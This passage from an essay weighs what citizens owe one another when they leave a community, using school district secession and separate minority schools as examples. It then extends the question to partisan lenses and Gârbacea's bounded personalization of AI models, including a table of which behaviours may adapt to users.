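The two sides also disagree about what people who leave owe to those who stay. In a 2020 interview with the legal scholar Jack Balkin, Somin said that Hirschman's worry applies only when three things are true: the leavers could have forced improvements that others could not, they would rather leave than do so, and the people who remain cannot leave. He said the better solution is often to make it possible for those people to leave too. Somin also considers it wrong to make anyone stay so that others can benefit from their taxes and influence, because people's labor doesn't belong to their community.

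That is a strong argument against forbidding people to leave, but a weaker one against asking them to contribute afterward. A state can tax residents of both towns and share the money between the towns without making anybody stay. But taxes can't replace the parents who complained most effectively, so some of the loss would remain.

Some critics want people to consider the whole country when they choose where to live. An article in Governing argues that Somin's advice to choose places that reflect one's values is hard to reconcile with concern about cultural and geographic division. Somin replies on The Volokh Conspiracy that decentralization can reduce hostility between the parties by lowering the stakes of national politics.

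The hardest disagreement is over whether a democracy needs its citizens to mix or only needs fair institutions. Shelby expects goodwill between races to follow from a just society. Madva asks how a country would become just if most white voters never see what life is like in poor Black neighborhoods and can easily believe that the people there already get their fair share. He concludes that some integration is probably necessary, but calls this conclusion speculative. The contact experiments suggest that living nearby would not be enough. Anderson agrees, and wants people to cooperate as equals.

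### A wealthy district and a minority's school

A hypothetical county spends $10 million a year on 1,000 students, or $10,000 each. A wealthy suburb with 200 of the students pays $4 million of the total. If the suburb secedes and keeps its taxes, it can spend $20,000 per student, leaving the county $7,500 for each of the other 800.

Now suppose the suburb stays, and a minority whose families pay $1 million in school taxes starts its own school for 200 students. If the school gets only that money, it has $5,000 per student, while the rest of the county has $11,250.

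Under Kukathas's principles, both groups could leave. His case is weaker for the suburb, because a school district is not an association that people joined, and its secession would also bind residents who voted against leaving. Somin's argument favors having more districts to choose from, but a new district gives outsiders another choice only if they can afford to live in it. His argument therefore supports secession much better in a suburb that allows apartments than in one that bans them through zoning.

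By Young's and Shelby's standards, the suburb should not keep $2 million more than an equal share, and the minority's school should get another $1 million. If the suburb gave up that money and opened itself to poorer residents, Young and Shelby would have much less to object to. Anderson's argument would still count against the secession, because the suburb's school board would not answer to the county's other families.

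The same argument counts against the minority's school. Its students would have less contact with better-connected classmates, and the majority would learn less about the minority. Madva considers the evidence for integrated schools robust and says that poor minority students gain the most from them, so a separate school could harm the children it is supposed to protect. But if those children face daily contempt in the shared schools, their parents may reasonably choose the separate school anyway. Anderson's argument supports improving the shared schools more than it supports closing the separate one.

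Neither Kukathas nor Somin has a good answer for the children, who didn't choose the school. Somin is right that children have more influence over their parents than over politics, but that doesn't help a child whose parents won't listen. Norton's condition helps more, because a good education would let the child leave later.

### Lenses, bounds and a common baseline for AI

Two objections to separate towns are much weaker against separate AI systems, because people can switch systems easily and doing so doesn't take money from schools. The main remaining question is what citizens need to have in common.

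Hall, who discloses consulting income from Meta, argues that people may have partisan AI if they choose it openly. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, he imagines someone asking ChatGPT whether governments should restrict gender-affirming care for minors. A system that personalizes without saying so might infer from earlier chats that the user supports trans inclusion and present only the best case against restrictions. Hall would have the system offer labeled lenses, such as LGBTQ+ rights or conservative social values. In his prototype, the user reads a neutral answer before choosing a lens.

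This resembles Somin's argument for deliberate choice, but an informed choice is harder here. A family can visit a town before moving, whereas someone who picks a lens on an unfamiliar subject can't see what it leaves out. The problem would remain for someone who chose a lens once and forgot about it, but reading a neutral answer first, or two opposing answers side by side, would reduce it.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) proposes "bounded personalization", which sorts a system's behavior into three groups.

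| Behavior | Rule |
|---|---|
| Style, tone, length, level of expertise | Adapt to the user |
| Value-laden or sensitive topics | Adapt only with transparency, user control and other safeguards |
| Factual accuracy, safety, content that harms others | Keep the same for everyone |

Gârbacea reasons that a preference for short answers mainly affects the user, while false information can hurt other people. Gârbacea also wants systems to keep showing users different viewpoints and notes that many people would rather not live in a filter bubble.

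The boundary between what a system may adapt and what needs safeguards is weakest for emphasis, which Gârbacea lists with style and tone as adaptable. Emphasis was the usual source of political slant in the Princeton audit, so on political subjects it needs safeguards too.

A single even-handed system would give everyone the same account of both sides, and the PARETO study suggests that people on both sides would approve. This would address only part of Anderson's concern, because people would encounter their opponents' reasons without meeting the opponents themselves.

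Even-handedness has drawbacks too. In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Harrison (2025) points out that neutral answers can favor the status quo, and that an answer can seem neutral to users and still be wrong. A single system might also make people less willing to take a position. Gârbacea cites a study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70 percent more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

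Any shared baseline, whether it governs one system or sets limits on many, has to contain somebody's values. According to Gârbacea, today's training data come mostly from English-speaking, Western and educated people. If feedback were pooled from all users, majorities could still outvote minorities. Letting a government decide risks the capture that Kukathas feared in his Union of Liberty. Hall suggests that political groups could help write the lenses that represent them, but no group can write the common baseline alone.

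Gârbacea's answer is open deliberation and rules that people can contest, as in a legal system. This is more likely to work if the baseline is narrow. People with different values can often accept the same facts, and may also agree that a system should say when it is taking a side, but they are much less likely to agree about abortion. With a narrow baseline, a religious minority could have a system that reflects its faith, much as it might have its own school, while its members still got the same facts about vaccines or election results as everyone else.
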